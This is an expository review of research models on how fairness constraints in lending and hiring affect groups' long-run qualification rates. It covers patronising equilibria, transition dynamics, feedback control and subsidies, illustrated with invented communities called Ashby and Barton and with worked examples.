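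The outcome depends on the size of the minority. If Barton supplied 10% of workers instead of 5%, an employer would lose less by refusing some of Ashby's unclear results than by hiring people from Barton who had failed. Barton would then face the same lenient standard that Ashby had before, and both communities would settle at 56%. In this example the switch happens when Barton's share of the workforce is about 8.6%. Coate and Loury prove that patronising equilibria can also arise with smooth score curves, for a range of payoffs, and their proof also requires the disadvantaged group to be small enough.

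They find that preferential hiring can widen a skill gap even where no stereotype exists. Suppose qualifying is harder in Barton because its schools are worse, and the thresholds for both communities are below the level at which the reward for qualifying is greatest. A modest requirement to hire more evenly lowers Barton's threshold and raises Ashby's, so fewer people qualify in Barton and more do in Ashby. If both thresholds are above that level, the same requirement narrows the gap. Whether equal acceptance rates help therefore depends on how strict the institution already is, and the answer can change in models where people respond differently.

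### Rewarding workers directly

Coate and Loury prefer a bonus for each worker from the disadvantaged group who gets the demanding job. The bonus increases ω, so qualifying becomes more attractive at any threshold. Employers notice that more people are qualified and lower the threshold, but the qualification rate does not fall as it does in the patronising equilibrium.

In the three-result example, a bonus of 0.02 would raise Barton's qualification rate from 49% to 50.4%. Employers would then start to accept unclear results, and the rate would rise to 57.6%. The government could then phase out the bonus, leaving Barton at 56%. A bonus of 0.01 would have no lasting effect, because the rate would stay below half and return to 49% when the payments stopped. Such a small bonus is enough only because this example starts close to the tipping point.

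Paying employers to hire from Barton is less reliable because it works by lowering the threshold. This increases the reward for qualifying until the threshold reaches the level where the reward peaks, and lowering it further reduces the reward. If the threshold for Ashby is already below that level, no payment to employers can remove the stereotype, and a large one can make it worse.

The bonus doesn't always work either. If employers believe that nobody in Barton is qualified, they give nobody there the demanding job, so nobody expects to receive the bonus and it changes nothing. Coate and Loury think affirmative action may be the only remedy in that case. Paying people to acquire the skills would be even more direct, but Coate and Loury assume that a government cannot observe how hard someone studies.

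### When one rule does not suit both groups

Coate and Loury's result for a shared threshold depends on the same-features assumption, which commercial credit scores probably violate. Liu, Wilson and colleagues also assume that people invest rationally in becoming qualified, but they drop the same-features assumption. They point out that with it, their model would lead to equal qualification rates under any hiring policy, which they consider unrealistic.

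If a single rule can identify every qualified person in both groups without error, T − F is 1 for everyone, and each group reaches the highest qualification rate its costs allow. Problems arise when each group has its own perfect rule but no single rule is perfect for both.

In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1. People in Ashby, to keep the same names, are qualified if they score above 0.4, and people in Barton if they score above 0.8, perhaps because coaching there raises everybody's score. Within each community, qualified people's scores are spread evenly above the dividing line, and unqualified people's scores evenly below it. The job is worth 0.6, costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer uses one threshold.

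| Shared threshold | Ashby qualified | Barton qualified | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | No |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.4, the employer judges everyone in Ashby correctly but accepts half of Barton's unqualified people, which halves the reward for qualifying there. At 0.8, the employer judges everyone in Barton correctly but refuses two-thirds of Ashby's qualified people. The rates are equal at 0.57, but if slightly more people qualify in Ashby, the employer does better by moving the threshold all the way down to 0.4. That increases the reward for qualifying in Ashby and reduces it in Barton, so Ashby's small lead becomes large.

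This can happen even when neither group has a built-in disadvantage. In a second example, the groups are mirror images, but different combinations of features identify the qualified members of each. If a good hire gains the employer more than a bad hire costs, the employer adopts the rule that suits the more qualified group, and that group stays ahead. The employer also earns more than it would with equal rates, so it has no incentive to restore the balance. If a bad hire costs more than a good one gains, the employer adopts the rule that suits the less qualified group, which then overtakes the other. The employer switches rules in the next round, and the process never settles.

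### Separate rules and cheaper qualifications

In the example with scores from 0 to 1, separate thresholds would bring the qualification rate in both communities to 60%. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists within each group, separate rules never leave any group less qualified than a shared rule would. Without perfect rules, an employer that judges Barton separately can fall into the trap Coate and Loury described, keeping the threshold high because few people there are qualified.

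To see what happens with imperfect scores, Liu, Wilson and colleagues ran simulations based on US credit scores from 2003. Summary statistics from a sample of 301,536 people gave them the distribution of scores among those who repaid and those who defaulted in each racial group. They then assumed that people could choose to invest in becoming able to repay. They offer the results as illustrations, not policy advice, since a capable business owner can default because of an economic shock that no investment would have prevented.

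With costs spread evenly, separate rules raised the final qualification rates of the White and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, each by less than three percentage points. The effects were much larger when the researchers compared the Asian and Hispanic groups using costs that clustered around two values. With these costs, a group judged separately could settle at more than one rate. If the initial rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of the two groups far less qualified than a shared rule did.

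Subsidies that make qualifying cheaper, such as tuition aid, had more consistent results. The researchers varied the average cost for the Black group and kept it at 0.6 for the others. Lower costs generally raised the Black group's final qualification rate under both shared and separate rules, although large subsidies reduced the rates of other groups. But when the average cost fell below 0.35, the Black group's own final rate began to fall, and at 0.30 with separate rules, it cycled instead of settling.

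Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that a subsidy always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, but they don't prove that the process will reach it. The cycle probably comes from overshooting. When nearly everybody qualifies, the lender becomes so lenient that people gain little by qualifying, and far fewer do so in the next round.

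## Do fairness constraints on each decision close the gap?

In Coate and Loury's model, a requirement to hire equally from both groups can lead to a patronising equilibrium, in which employers hold one group to a lower standard and so give its members less reason to qualify. Getting a loan or a job can also change a person directly. If it does, the long-run effect of a fairness constraint depends largely on whether acceptance helps people or makes them complacent.

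### Help and lost motivation

Zhang and colleagues describe each group by four probabilities of being qualified in the next round. For qualified people, the probability is p₁₁ if the bank accepts them and p₁₀ if it refuses them. For unqualified people, it is p₀₁ if the bank accepts them and p₀₀ if it refuses them. With T and F as the group's true and false positive rates, the shares of qualified people who stay qualified and of unqualified people who become qualified are

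r = p₁₁ × T + p₁₀ × (1 − T)

u = p₀₁ × F + p₀₀ × (1 − F)

and the next qualification rate is r × s + u × (1 − s), as before. The four probabilities may differ between groups, and so may the score curves. The bank knows each group's curves and sets a separate threshold for each.

In this model, acceptance can help people become or stay qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or make them less motivated to do so, which they call "lack of motivation". The leg-up effect dominates in a group if acceptance never lowers anyone's chance of being qualified next time, and lack of motivation dominates if acceptance never raises it. If acceptance raises that chance for qualified people and lowers it for unqualified ones, or the reverse, small changes in the numbers can overturn the conclusions.

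A simplified version shows why the direction matters. Suppose acceptance changes everyone's chance by the same amount h, which may be negative. Let b be the chance for an unqualified person whom the bank refuses, and c the extra chance that an already qualified person has. With a for the acceptance rate, the update becomes

s(t+1) = b + c × s(t) + h × a(t)

If c and h are the same in both communities, the gap settles at

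s_A − s_B = (b_A − b_B + h × (a_A − a_B)) / (1 − c)

Demographic parity sets a_A equal to a_B, so it removes the part of the gap that comes from unequal acceptance but leaves the part that comes from unequal circumstances.

Let b be 0.36 in Ashby and 0.24 in Barton, perhaps because Ashby has better schools, and let c be 0.2. For simplicity, suppose the bank can tell exactly who is qualified, so without a constraint it accepts everyone who is qualified and nobody else.

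| Effect of acceptance | Ashby qualified | Barton qualified | Gap in points | Gap under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points to the chance | 60% | 40% | 20 | 15 |
| Takes 20 points off the chance | 36% | 24% | 12 | 15 |

Ashby's larger share of loans is an advantage when loans help and a handicap when they reduce motivation. Demographic parity removes that effect in both cases.

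Theorem 4 in the paper generalizes this to groups with the same score curves but different transition probabilities. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the gap or leave it unchanged if help dominates. If lost motivation dominates, neither narrows the gap and both can widen it. The worse-off group never overtakes the other.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theorem with score curves of the same shape as the bank's and 18 randomly generated sets of transition probabilities. In the nine sets where lost motivation dominated, demographic parity widened the final gap by 0.6 to 9.5 percentage points. In the nine where help dominated, it narrowed the gap by 0.1 to 25 points, but by less than four points in six of them. Equal opportunity changed the gap in the same direction in every set, but by less.

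### When the groups' scores differ

Theorem 3 concerns groups that would reach equal qualification rates without any constraint. Imposing either demographic parity or equal opportunity preserves that equality if the groups' score curves are the same and breaks it if they differ.

Equality between groups with different curves is usually a coincidence in which two differences cancel out, so a constraint that removes only one of them can open a gap. Suppose scores are noisier in Barton, so that when half of each community is qualified, a cautious bank accepts 40% of Ashby and 30% of Barton. Conditions for people without loans are slightly better in Barton, where b is 0.34, than in Ashby, where it is 0.32. If c and h are both 0.2, both communities settle at 50%. Demographic parity removes Barton's disadvantage in lending but leaves its advantage in b, so Barton ends up 2.5 points ahead. Zhang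 and colleagues regard natural equality as much rarer than natural inequality, which limits the theorem's practical importance.

In Theorem 5, the groups respond identically to decisions and their qualified people score alike, but unqualified people in Barton tend to score lower than those in Ashby. Help dominates, and the bank gains enough from a good loan, relative to its loss on a bad one, to accept some unqualified people. Without a constraint, Ashby ends up with the higher qualification rate, because its unqualified people are harder to tell from good borrowers, so they get more of the loans that would help them. Equal opportunity always narrows this gap without reversing it. Demographic parity either narrows it or puts Barton ahead.

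The reversal was tiny in the paper's nine random examples. Unconstrained gaps ranged from 0.2 to 26 points, and demographic parity reduced all of them to less than 0.2. It put Barton ahead in five cases, by at most 0.06 of a point. The simplified update explains why demographic parity works so well here. If b, c and h are the same in both communities and the bank accepts both at the same rate, then the next gap is c times the current one, and the gap eventually closes completely. The small gaps that remained in the simulations come from loans affecting qualified and unqualified people differently.

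So demographic parity does best where scores differ between groups but people's circumstances do not. Someone choosing a constraint would need to know which kind of difference produced the gap, but Zhang and colleagues say that transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure.

### Real data with invented dynamics

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used FICO credit-score data for a population that was 12% Black and 88% White, with initial repayment rates of 34% and 76%. The data cover only one point in time, so the researchers had to invent the probabilities of being qualified next time. They set these at 0.9 for qualified people who got a loan and 0.1 for unqualified people who did not. For qualified people who were denied a loan and unqualified people who got one, they tried five values between 0.1 and 0.9.

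When both groups had the same transition probabilities, demographic parity generally led to nearly equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity was less reliable, but it could also produce equality if qualified people whom the lender refused were likely to stay qualified. If they were not, the final gap grew as loans became more helpful to unqualified borrowers. The inequality worsened when the researchers gave Black borrowers lower transition probabilities, including a 0.1 chance of becoming qualified after a refusal, against 0.4 for White borrowers.

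The real data contribute less to these results than the 34% and 76% suggest. If the loop has a single equilibrium and reaches it, the final rates depend only on the score curves, the group sizes, and the assumed payoffs and transitions, not on the initial rates. The simulation therefore cannot show whether demographic parity would close the actual gap in repayment.

A second simulation, which did not test fairness constraints, used COMPAS data on 5,278 defendants. Here "qualified" means that the person reoffends, and "acceptance" means prison. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that prison makes reoffending less likely, imprisoning more people lowered long-run reoffending in every case where the rate settled. When they assumed that prison makes reoffending more likely, imprisoning fewer people lowered it in 99% of cases. Under the first assumption, the reoffending rate kept jumping between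 two values in 29% of the sets of transitions they tried. The theorems do not rule this out, because they compare equilibria without proving that the loop reaches them.

Two reviewers of the paper by Zhang and colleagues objected to a draft that assumed prison reduces reoffending, citing studies that found the opposite. The published version reports both possibilities. Another reviewer pointed out that people in the model respond only to decisions made about them. For example, seeing the bank refuse most of their neighbours does not make them less likely to become qualified.

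### Fewer loans in Ashby or more in Barton?

Mouzannar and colleagues allow for that kind of response. In their model, r and u can be any smooth functions of how many qualified and how many unqualified people in the community the bank accepts. They assume that the two communities respond in the same way and that the bank knows exactly who is qualified.

Suppose the qualification rates are 60% in Ashby and 30% in Barton. Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone who is qualified and nobody else. To satisfy demographic parity at the lowest cost, it can lend to 30% of each community, which means accepting only half of Ashby's qualified people. Or it can lend to 60% of each, which means accepting all of Barton's qualified people and about 43% of its unqualified people (30 of the 70 in every 100 residents).

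The bank's choice depends on the payoffs and the sizes of the communities, but not on the size of the qualification gap. Raising the common lending rate by one point adds qualified borrowers in Ashby and unqualified ones in Barton. If the bank gains 1.25 from a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one, it profits from the increase when Ashby has more than 44% of the population. The bank is therefore likely to give a disadvantaged group extra loans if that group is small, and to cut lending to the other group if it is large.

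Cutting loans in Ashby is the surer way to equality. The bank still lends to all the qualified people in Barton, and only to them. Ashby now gets loans at Barton's rate, and all of them go to qualified people, so r and u are the same in both places. The gap in the next round is then (r − u) times the current gap. Mouzannar and colleagues assume that qualified people are at least as likely to be qualified next time as unqualified people are, so r − u is never negative, and the gap shrinks towards zero. But the constraint does not change Barton's path, so the two communities become equal because Ashby falls to Barton's level.

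If the bank instead makes extra loans in Barton, Ashby's treatment doesn't change, so Ashby reaches the qualification rate it would have reached anyway. If Barton catches up, it does so at that higher rate. But Barton may not catch up, because the bank now accepts many unqualified people there and none in Ashby, so r and u can differ between the two communities.

An invented example shows the possible outcomes. In each round, 90% of qualified people stay qualified. If the bank accepts at least half of a community, 20% of its unqualified people become qualified, because they see that qualifying is worthwhile. Otherwise only 5% do. In the last row, unqualified people in Barton find that they can often borrow anyway, so only 2% become qualified.

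| Policy | Final rate in Ashby | Final rate in Barton |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 67% | 33% |
| Fewer loans in Ashby | 33% | 33% |
| More loans in Barton, which encourage people | 67% | 67% |
| More loans in Barton, which discourage people | 67% | 17% |

The last row resembles a patronising equilibrium. Mouzannar and colleagues connect it with the "mismatch hypothesis" that accepting less qualified students to university can reduce the number of qualified people over time. Their model allows both this outcome and its opposite, and it cannot be used to determine which is more common.

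The policies also affect the bank's profit differently. If the communities would have become equal without a constraint, making fewer loans in Ashby never increases profit in any round, but making extra loans in Barton can increase total profit over time if the gap would otherwise close slowly and the loans close it much faster. If the communities would not have become equal without a constraint, making fewer loans in Ashby does not raise long-run profit and may lower it, while extra loans in Barton do not lower it if they equalise the rates.

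Anyone who cares about the level of qualification as well as equality has a hard choice, because extra loans might raise Barton's qualification rate to 67% or lower it to 17%. Most of these proofs use a version of the model in which change is gradual. Mouzannar and colleagues think this is realistic, and give the example of the share of Americans with bachelor's degrees, which rose from 13% to 32% among men and from 8% to 33% among women between 1967 and 2015.

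### A fine for unequal acceptance

Regulators may prefer to fine a bank for unequal lending rates rather than forbid them. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* studies a fine that grows with the gap in acceptance rates between groups. It assumes that everyone responds to decisions in the same way, whatever their group. If every change in qualification has some chance of happening, the groups always end up with equal qualification rates when there is no fine, but a fine may keep those rates apart.

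In the paper's example, two groups of equal size contain applicants worth +2, −1 or −2 to the institution. In the first group 60% are worth +2, compared with 40% in the second, so the initial acceptance gap is 20 percentage points. Acceptance doesn't affect the later prospects of people at +2 or −2, but it makes those at −1 more likely to fall to −2 and less likely to rise.

The fine is λ times the acceptance gap. Since each group is half of the population, the institution loses 0.5 for each unit by which it narrows the gap by accepting people at −1. If λ is below 0.5, it prefers the fine to narrowing the gap, and the gap disappears without any change in policy. If λ is above 1, it also gains by accepting people at −2 or refusing people at +2, so it equalises acceptance at once. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, it accepts people at −1 from the second group, who are the ones acceptance harms, and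 makes no other change. The second group then never catches up, and the acceptance gap grows beyond its original 20 points.

A weak fine can therefore be worse than no fine or a strict one. But equal acceptance under a strict fine is weak evidence that the groups are equally qualified, since the institution may be accepting people it expects to lose money on.

The paper also reports simulations based on grades from more than 20,000 US law students, whom it divides into White and non-White. Again the data are static and the dynamics are invented. Under a moderate fine, the acceptance gap ended up larger than it began in seven of the 20 runs, each of which used a random set of transition probabilities. The paper's theorem implies that without the fine, the gap would have vanished in all 20. A higher fine eliminated the gap at the start, but in some runs the gap reappeared as grades changed,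 because the fine was no longer high enough to enforce equal acceptance.

Seven in 20 doesn't estimate how often such fines would backfire in reality, because the random transition probabilities include many in which admission to law school makes people's grades worse. The paper also tested 100 random sets in which acceptance never made people less likely to improve or more likely to decline, and people could move only one grade level at a time. The groups converged in all 100, with fines of various sizes. The paper proves that under these conditions the only steady state is one in which the groups are alike. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that constraints are safer when acceptance helps.

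However, at least one of the harmful cases was robust to changes in the transitions. The researchers took a set of transitions that led to a larger gap and made ten copies with substantial random noise added. Nine of the ten still produced a larger gap.

### Harm after one loan

The 2018 paper by Liu, Dean and colleagues, which followed borrowers for a single step, did much to interest machine learning researchers in these effects. In their model, people's scores change while the chance of repayment at each score stays the same. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* points out that Zhang and colleagues do the opposite, keeping the score curves fixed and letting qualification change.

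Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above five-sixths.

People with between a two-thirds and an 83% chance of repaying would raise their scores on average if they got a loan, though the bank would lose money on them. A fairness constraint that lowers Barton's threshold into this range therefore raises scores. If it lowers the threshold further, the additional borrowers' scores fall on average, and someone with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 15 points. Liu, Dean and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lower the threshold so far that the group the constraint was meant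 to help ends up with lower scores than if the bank had maximised profit.

Their model covers only one step, so it cannot show whether the damage lasts. A borrower who defaults could be shut out permanently if lower scores lead to refusals and refusals leave scores unchanged, but the harm could fade if people recover on their own.

### When a fairer policy pays off later

Valdrighi and colleagues adapted the same model to ask whether a fairer lending policy could also be better for the bank once borrowers have responded. On today's data, such a policy usually leaves the bank worse off.

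A bank can gain by lending to someone at the break-even point, because the loan has an expected profit of zero today and may lead to profitable loans later. With the payoffs above, the break-even point is an 83% chance of repaying. If the borrower repays and their chance rises to 90%, the next loan to them has an expected profit of 0.4. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time. Accepting them therefore has an expected future value of 0.83 × 0.4, or about 0.33, while refusing them has none. For a borrower slightly below the break-even point, the expected future gain still exceeds the small expected loss today.

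Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies that give fairness a weight between 0 and 1. A policy is a bad choice in hindsight if, after borrowers respond, some fairer policy would have left the bank no worse off and made the bank or the worse-off group better off. They prove that every policy with a small enough weight, including zero, is a bad choice if two conditions hold. First, the fairness measure must be designed to improve the worse-off group's position without reducing anyone else's acceptance rate. Second, accepting someone from that group at the break-even point must, on average, make them less costly to the bank afterward than refusing them would.

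A bank can be more generous when a successful loan helps the borrower more. In simulations with FICO data on Black and White borrowers, a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. When repayment added 37.5 points, weights below about 0.09 were bad choices. This limit rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and 0.27 when it added 150. At these three limits, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the threshold for White applicants stayed the same.

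The result changed when the fairness measure was the difference between the groups' rejection rates. The bank can shrink that difference by refusing more White applicants, and at a fairness weight of about 0.4, it raised their threshold from around 600 to 700. White borrowers made up 88% of the population, so the bank lost more future profit by refusing them than it gained from Black borrowers, and it did best by ignoring fairness. As in Mouzannar and colleagues' model, the effect depends on whether the constraint adds loans in one group or removes them from the other.

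Valdrighi and colleagues look only one step ahead, and they count a policy as fairer if its rejections are more equal or less frequent, which need not make qualification rates equal. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* covers many rounds. Its standard, a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores, is closer to equal qualification. Meeting that limit in a single round can cost the bank nearly all its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can be low if the bank lends at a loss to people whose scores are likely to rise.

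A bank that judges its policy by accuracy, counting each refusal of someone who would have repaid as an error, can also gain when borrowers become less likely to repay. Suppose 100 people each have a 50% chance of repaying, and that defaulting lowers a person's chance to 10% while repaying leaves it unchanged. If the bank refuses them all, it makes 50 errors now and 50 in the next round. If it accepts them all, the 50 defaults also count as 50 errors now. In the next round, it refuses the 50 who defaulted, of whom only five would have repaid, and it makes 25 errors on the other 50 whatever it decides. The bank then makes 30 errors instead of 50, but the number of people who would repay has also fallen from 50 to 30.

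Valdrighi and colleagues found this pattern in the FICO data when they assumed that scores could only fall. As the weight on fairness rose from zero, the lender's accuracy after deployment improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. When they measured the lender's profit instead, the improvement disappeared.

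## What can equalise the rates, and does equality last?

Whether a fairness constraint narrows the gap depends on how people respond to the bank's decisions. Raab and Liu looked for policies that would work when people copy successful neighbours. In a simulation of two groups of equal size, they compared a shared threshold, demographic parity, a separate profit-maximising threshold for each group, and their own method, feedback control, which adjusts the thresholds according to the size of the gap.

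The table applies the four policies to Ashby and Barton, using the payoffs from that simulation. The communities start with qualification rates of 63.4% and 22.4%, and would stay there permanently under a shared threshold. In each cell, Ashby's figure comes first.

| Policy | Thresholds at the start | Qualified people accepted at the start | Rates after one round | Final rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
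| Shared threshold | 0.03 / 0.03 | 83% / 83% | 63% / 22% | 63% / 22% |
| Demographic parity | 0.44 / −0.60 | 71% / 94% | 75% / 13% | 88% / 0% |
| Separate thresholds | −0.39 / 0.51 | 92% / 69% | 52% / 35% | 43% / 43% |
| Feedback control | −0.06 / 0.15 | 85% / 80% | 61% / 25% | 43% / 43% |

Demographic parity gives Barton the most loans at the start but leaves it the least qualified. To accept 48% of each community, the bank has to lend to about a third of Barton's unqualified people. Unqualified borrowers do best in this simulation, so their neighbours copy them. As fewer people in Barton qualify, the bank has to lower the threshold there again. In the end it lends to about 75% of each community, and almost nobody in Barton is qualified. Raab and Liu identify this as the patronising equilibrium that Coate and Loury described, although here it arises because people copy their neighbours,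 not because they weigh whether qualifying is worthwhile.

Separate thresholds close the gap in qualification rates even though the bank is only pursuing profit. Each community's threshold depends on its own qualification rate, so the two rates move independently to the only stable value, 42.9%. The gap falls below one percentage point after four rounds. But the gap in lending widens at first, from 58% of Ashby and 30% of Barton under the shared threshold to 68% and 21% in the first round of separate thresholds.

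### Steering by the gap

Feedback control starts from the shared threshold and moves it in opposite directions for the two communities. Write m for a community's share of the total population and ε for the strength of the intervention. The changes are

Ashby: −ε × m_B × (s_A − s_B) / (s_A × (1 − s_A))

Barton: +ε × m_A × (s_A − s_B) / (s_B × (1 − s_B))

Ashby has the higher qualification rate, so its threshold falls and Barton's rises. With communities of equal size and ε = 0.1, as in the table, Ashby's threshold changes by −0.09 and Barton's by +0.12.

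Being stricter with the less qualified community helps because a higher threshold hurts unqualified people more than qualified people. Raising Barton's threshold from 0.03 to 0.15 reduces the share of its qualified people that the bank accepts from 83% to 80%, and the share of its unqualified people from 15% to 12.5%. The average success of qualified people falls from 0.92 to 0.90, but that of unqualified people falls from 0.92 to 0.78, because they had so much to gain from a loan. Qualification then spreads in Barton, and the opposite happens in Ashby.

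Raab and Liu prove that, for small adjustments, the overall qualification rate stays the same while the gap shrinks in proportion to ε. At a strength of 0.1, the gap shrinks by about 12% a round and takes about 28 rounds to fall below one point.

However, the direction of the adjustment depends on the payoffs. In another of their simulations, unqualified people do equally well with or without a loan, so a stricter threshold makes qualifying less attractive. Raab and Liu give ε a negative value there, which makes the bank more lenient in Barton. A regulator who used a negative value in the main simulation would widen the gap by about 12% in the first round. So before using this method, a regulator would have to know how people respond to a stricter standard, which is hard to find out without trying one.

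### Who pays for equality?

Separate thresholds and feedback control both lower Ashby's qualification rate. With equally large communities, Ashby loses about 20 qualified people per 100 residents and Barton gains about 20, so the region has as many qualified people as before. Ashby would lose less if Barton were smaller. If Barton had a tenth of the population and a qualification rate of 22.4%, Ashby's rate would be about 45% at the same overall rate, and equalising the rates would lower it by only two points.

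Some of Barton's current residents are also worse off under separate thresholds. About 22 of every 100 residents are qualified. The shared threshold excludes four of them, and separate thresholds exclude seven in the first round, although most of the extra people refused would have got a loan in Ashby. Barton's unqualified residents lose more loans, as the number accepted falls from 12 to five per 100 residents. From the second round on, Barton gets more loans than it did under the shared threshold, and after three rounds it has also received more in total.

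Feedback control reduces the burden in any one round but makes it last for more rounds. Barton needs a certain total push to reach 42.9%, and the push in each round is roughly proportional to how far its threshold is above 0.03. So the excess summed over all rounds is about three-quarters of a point, whether the bank moves quickly or slowly.

A defender can call this fair because a shared threshold would keep Barton behind forever, and because Barton's residents benefit from the change within a few rounds. But if the bank refuses someone in the first round who would have repaid, that person has a reasonable complaint. The complaint is especially strong under feedback control, because the bank refuses that person to influence what the neighbours learn. Levelling down gives people in Ashby a complaint too. Raab and Liu acknowledge a conflict between fair means and fair ends, and present feedback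 control as a way to keep violations of equalised odds small in each round. Whether the end justifies those violations remains open, as does whether the law would allow them.

They also suggest loosening all the thresholds at once, so that the bank refuses nobody whom a shared threshold would have accepted in the same round. In the example, the bank would lower both thresholds by a further 0.12, which returns Barton's to 0.03 and puts Ashby's at about −0.18. In the first round, Barton's qualification rate stays at 22.4%, because nothing has changed there, while Ashby's falls to 57%. The overall qualification rate is therefore lower in the next round, and the shared threshold that the bank would have chosen rises to about 0.09. Barton now faces that threshold, and only then does its qualification rate start to rise. The two rates still end up at 42.9%, but the bank comes to refuse people in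 Barton whom it would have accepted before the programme began.

### Changing people's chances

If circumstances differ enough between the groups, no choice of thresholds can equalise the rates. Zhang and colleagues work out when this happens in their model, where a person's chance of being qualified next time depends on whether they are qualified now and on the bank's decision. Suppose that acceptance helps. A community's qualification rate is then lowest if the bank refuses everybody and highest if it accepts everybody:

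lowest = p₀₀ / (p₀₀ + 1 − p₁₀)

highest = p₀₁ / (p₀₁ + 1 − p₁₁)

As before, the first digit is 1 for a qualified person, and the second is 1 for an accepted one. If acceptance reduces motivation instead, the two limits swap places. By Proposition 2 in the paper, suitable thresholds exist if the two communities' ranges overlap, and no threshold policy can equalise the rates if they don't. (The paper presents its ranges as qualification rates, but its formula gives the odds against being qualified, so the version here converts them.)

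The invented figures below show how the limits work.

| | p₁₁ | p₁₀ | p₀₁ | p₀₀ | Possible rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18–71% |
| Barton | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5–17% |
| Barton with support for borrowers | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5–50% |

Without support, Ashby's qualification rate would stay slightly above Barton's even if the bank refused everybody in Ashby and accepted everybody in Barton. Support, such as training for people who receive loans, makes it possible to equalise the rates at any level from 18% to 50%, although a level near the bottom of that range would be a poor result for both communities.

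By Proposition 3, raising any of the four probabilities in a group raises that group's final qualification rate, as long as the loop has only one equilibrium. This holds even if loans make people complacent. The bank becomes more lenient when more people are qualified, which may undo part of the gain but not all of it. If the rate ended up no higher than before, the bank would have no reason to be more lenient. Support has an advantage over changing the thresholds because it can help Barton without making Ashby worse off.

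Supporting everybody does not necessarily narrow the gap, though. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with FICO credit scores. When they raised the chance that unqualified borrowers would become qualified, repayment rates always rose. The racial gap changed little when qualified people who were refused loans rarely stayed qualified, but could change a lot when they usually did.

A bank can also raise both rates without a support programme if it gives up some immediate profit. Many pairs of thresholds satisfy demographic parity, for example, and the bank normally picks the most profitable pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that a more lenient pair raises the qualification rate in both groups if acceptance helps people qualify, and that a stricter pair raises both rates if acceptance reduces motivation. The bank's long-run profit does not have to fall.

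### Equal hiring at the entrance

Demographic parity greatly lowers Barton's qualification rate in Raab and Liu's simulation, but Hu and Chen found that a similar rule can create lasting equality if it applies only to entry-level jobs. In their model, workers start in a temporary labour market, where firms must hire from each group in proportion to its size, and then move into a permanent labour market, where firms can hire whomever they like.

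Before looking for work, people decide how much to invest in education, and those who invest more are more likely to be qualified. Once hired, they choose between high and low effort, and high effort is easier for those who are qualified. Each worker's results go on a record that firms in the permanent market can see. These results also count towards the group's reputation, the share of its members who have recently produced good results.

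Reputation matters because the same education costs more for someone from a group with a low reputation than for an equally able person from the other group. Hu and Chen base this on research about how segregated neighbourhoods limit access to resources for learning. If firms ignore group membership and hire only on education, they treat equally educated people alike, but the group with the lower reputation still invests less in education, gets fewer of the jobs and keeps its low reputation.

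The hiring rule breaks this cycle by letting more members of the disadvantaged group build a record. Their good results raise the group's reputation, which makes education cheaper for the next generation. Eventually the same share of each group produces good results. Firms then hire equally from both groups by choice, so the rule has no further effect and the government can drop it. Under some market conditions, this outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than they would be under group-blind hiring or hiring that uses group averages.

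The rule probably avoids a patronising equilibrium because workers who get an entry-level job under a lower standard still need good results to win a skilled job later. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the quota applies to the demanding job itself, and workers have nothing further to prove once they have it.

The result also depends on why education costs one group more than the other. Hu and Chen assume that ability has the same distribution in both groups, so the costs differ only because of reputation, which hiring can change. If education cost more in Barton because the nearest college was 100 miles away, a better reputation might not be enough to equalise the rates.

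### Lenders that plan ahead

Most of the institutions discussed so far consider only the current round. Under the investment policy in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, the institution plans further ahead and accepts everyone whose score is likely to rise, even at an immediate loss.

With the profits and score changes from the earlier single-loan example, a loan to a borrower with a 75% chance of repaying loses the bank 0.5 units on average but raises the borrower's score by about 19 points. After repaying enough loans, that borrower becomes profitable.

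This policy uses one rule for both groups, and it narrows the gap because scores have a maximum. People whose scores tend to rise eventually reach that maximum, whichever group they belong to, and can't get any further ahead. The process equalises by raising scores, but it leaves out anyone whose score would probably fall after a loan. If Barton has more of these people, part of the gap remains, and the paper's guarantees allow for this.

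In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap in average scores and earned more than three other policies. One maximised immediate profit, one kept the expected gap below a small limit, and one forced it to zero in every round.

One of the paper's theorems about profit relies on generous assumptions, including that every success cuts a borrower's chance of failing next time by at least two-thirds. Somebody with a 30% chance of defaulting would have at most a 10% chance after one repaid loan and about 3% after two. The policy still did well in the simulation, which did not meet this condition. But a bank would also need enough capital to wait for its returns, and some assurance that borrowers who improved would not move to a competitor.

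The lender in that paper knows how scores respond to loans. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) studies a lender that must learn this through reinforcement learning, by trying different actions and observing the results. It aims to minimise total losses over many rounds while keeping total unfairness within a limit. The gap between groups' qualification rates can serve as the measure of unfairness. An algorithm that considers only the current round cannot use this measure, because its decisions do not change who is qualified in that round.

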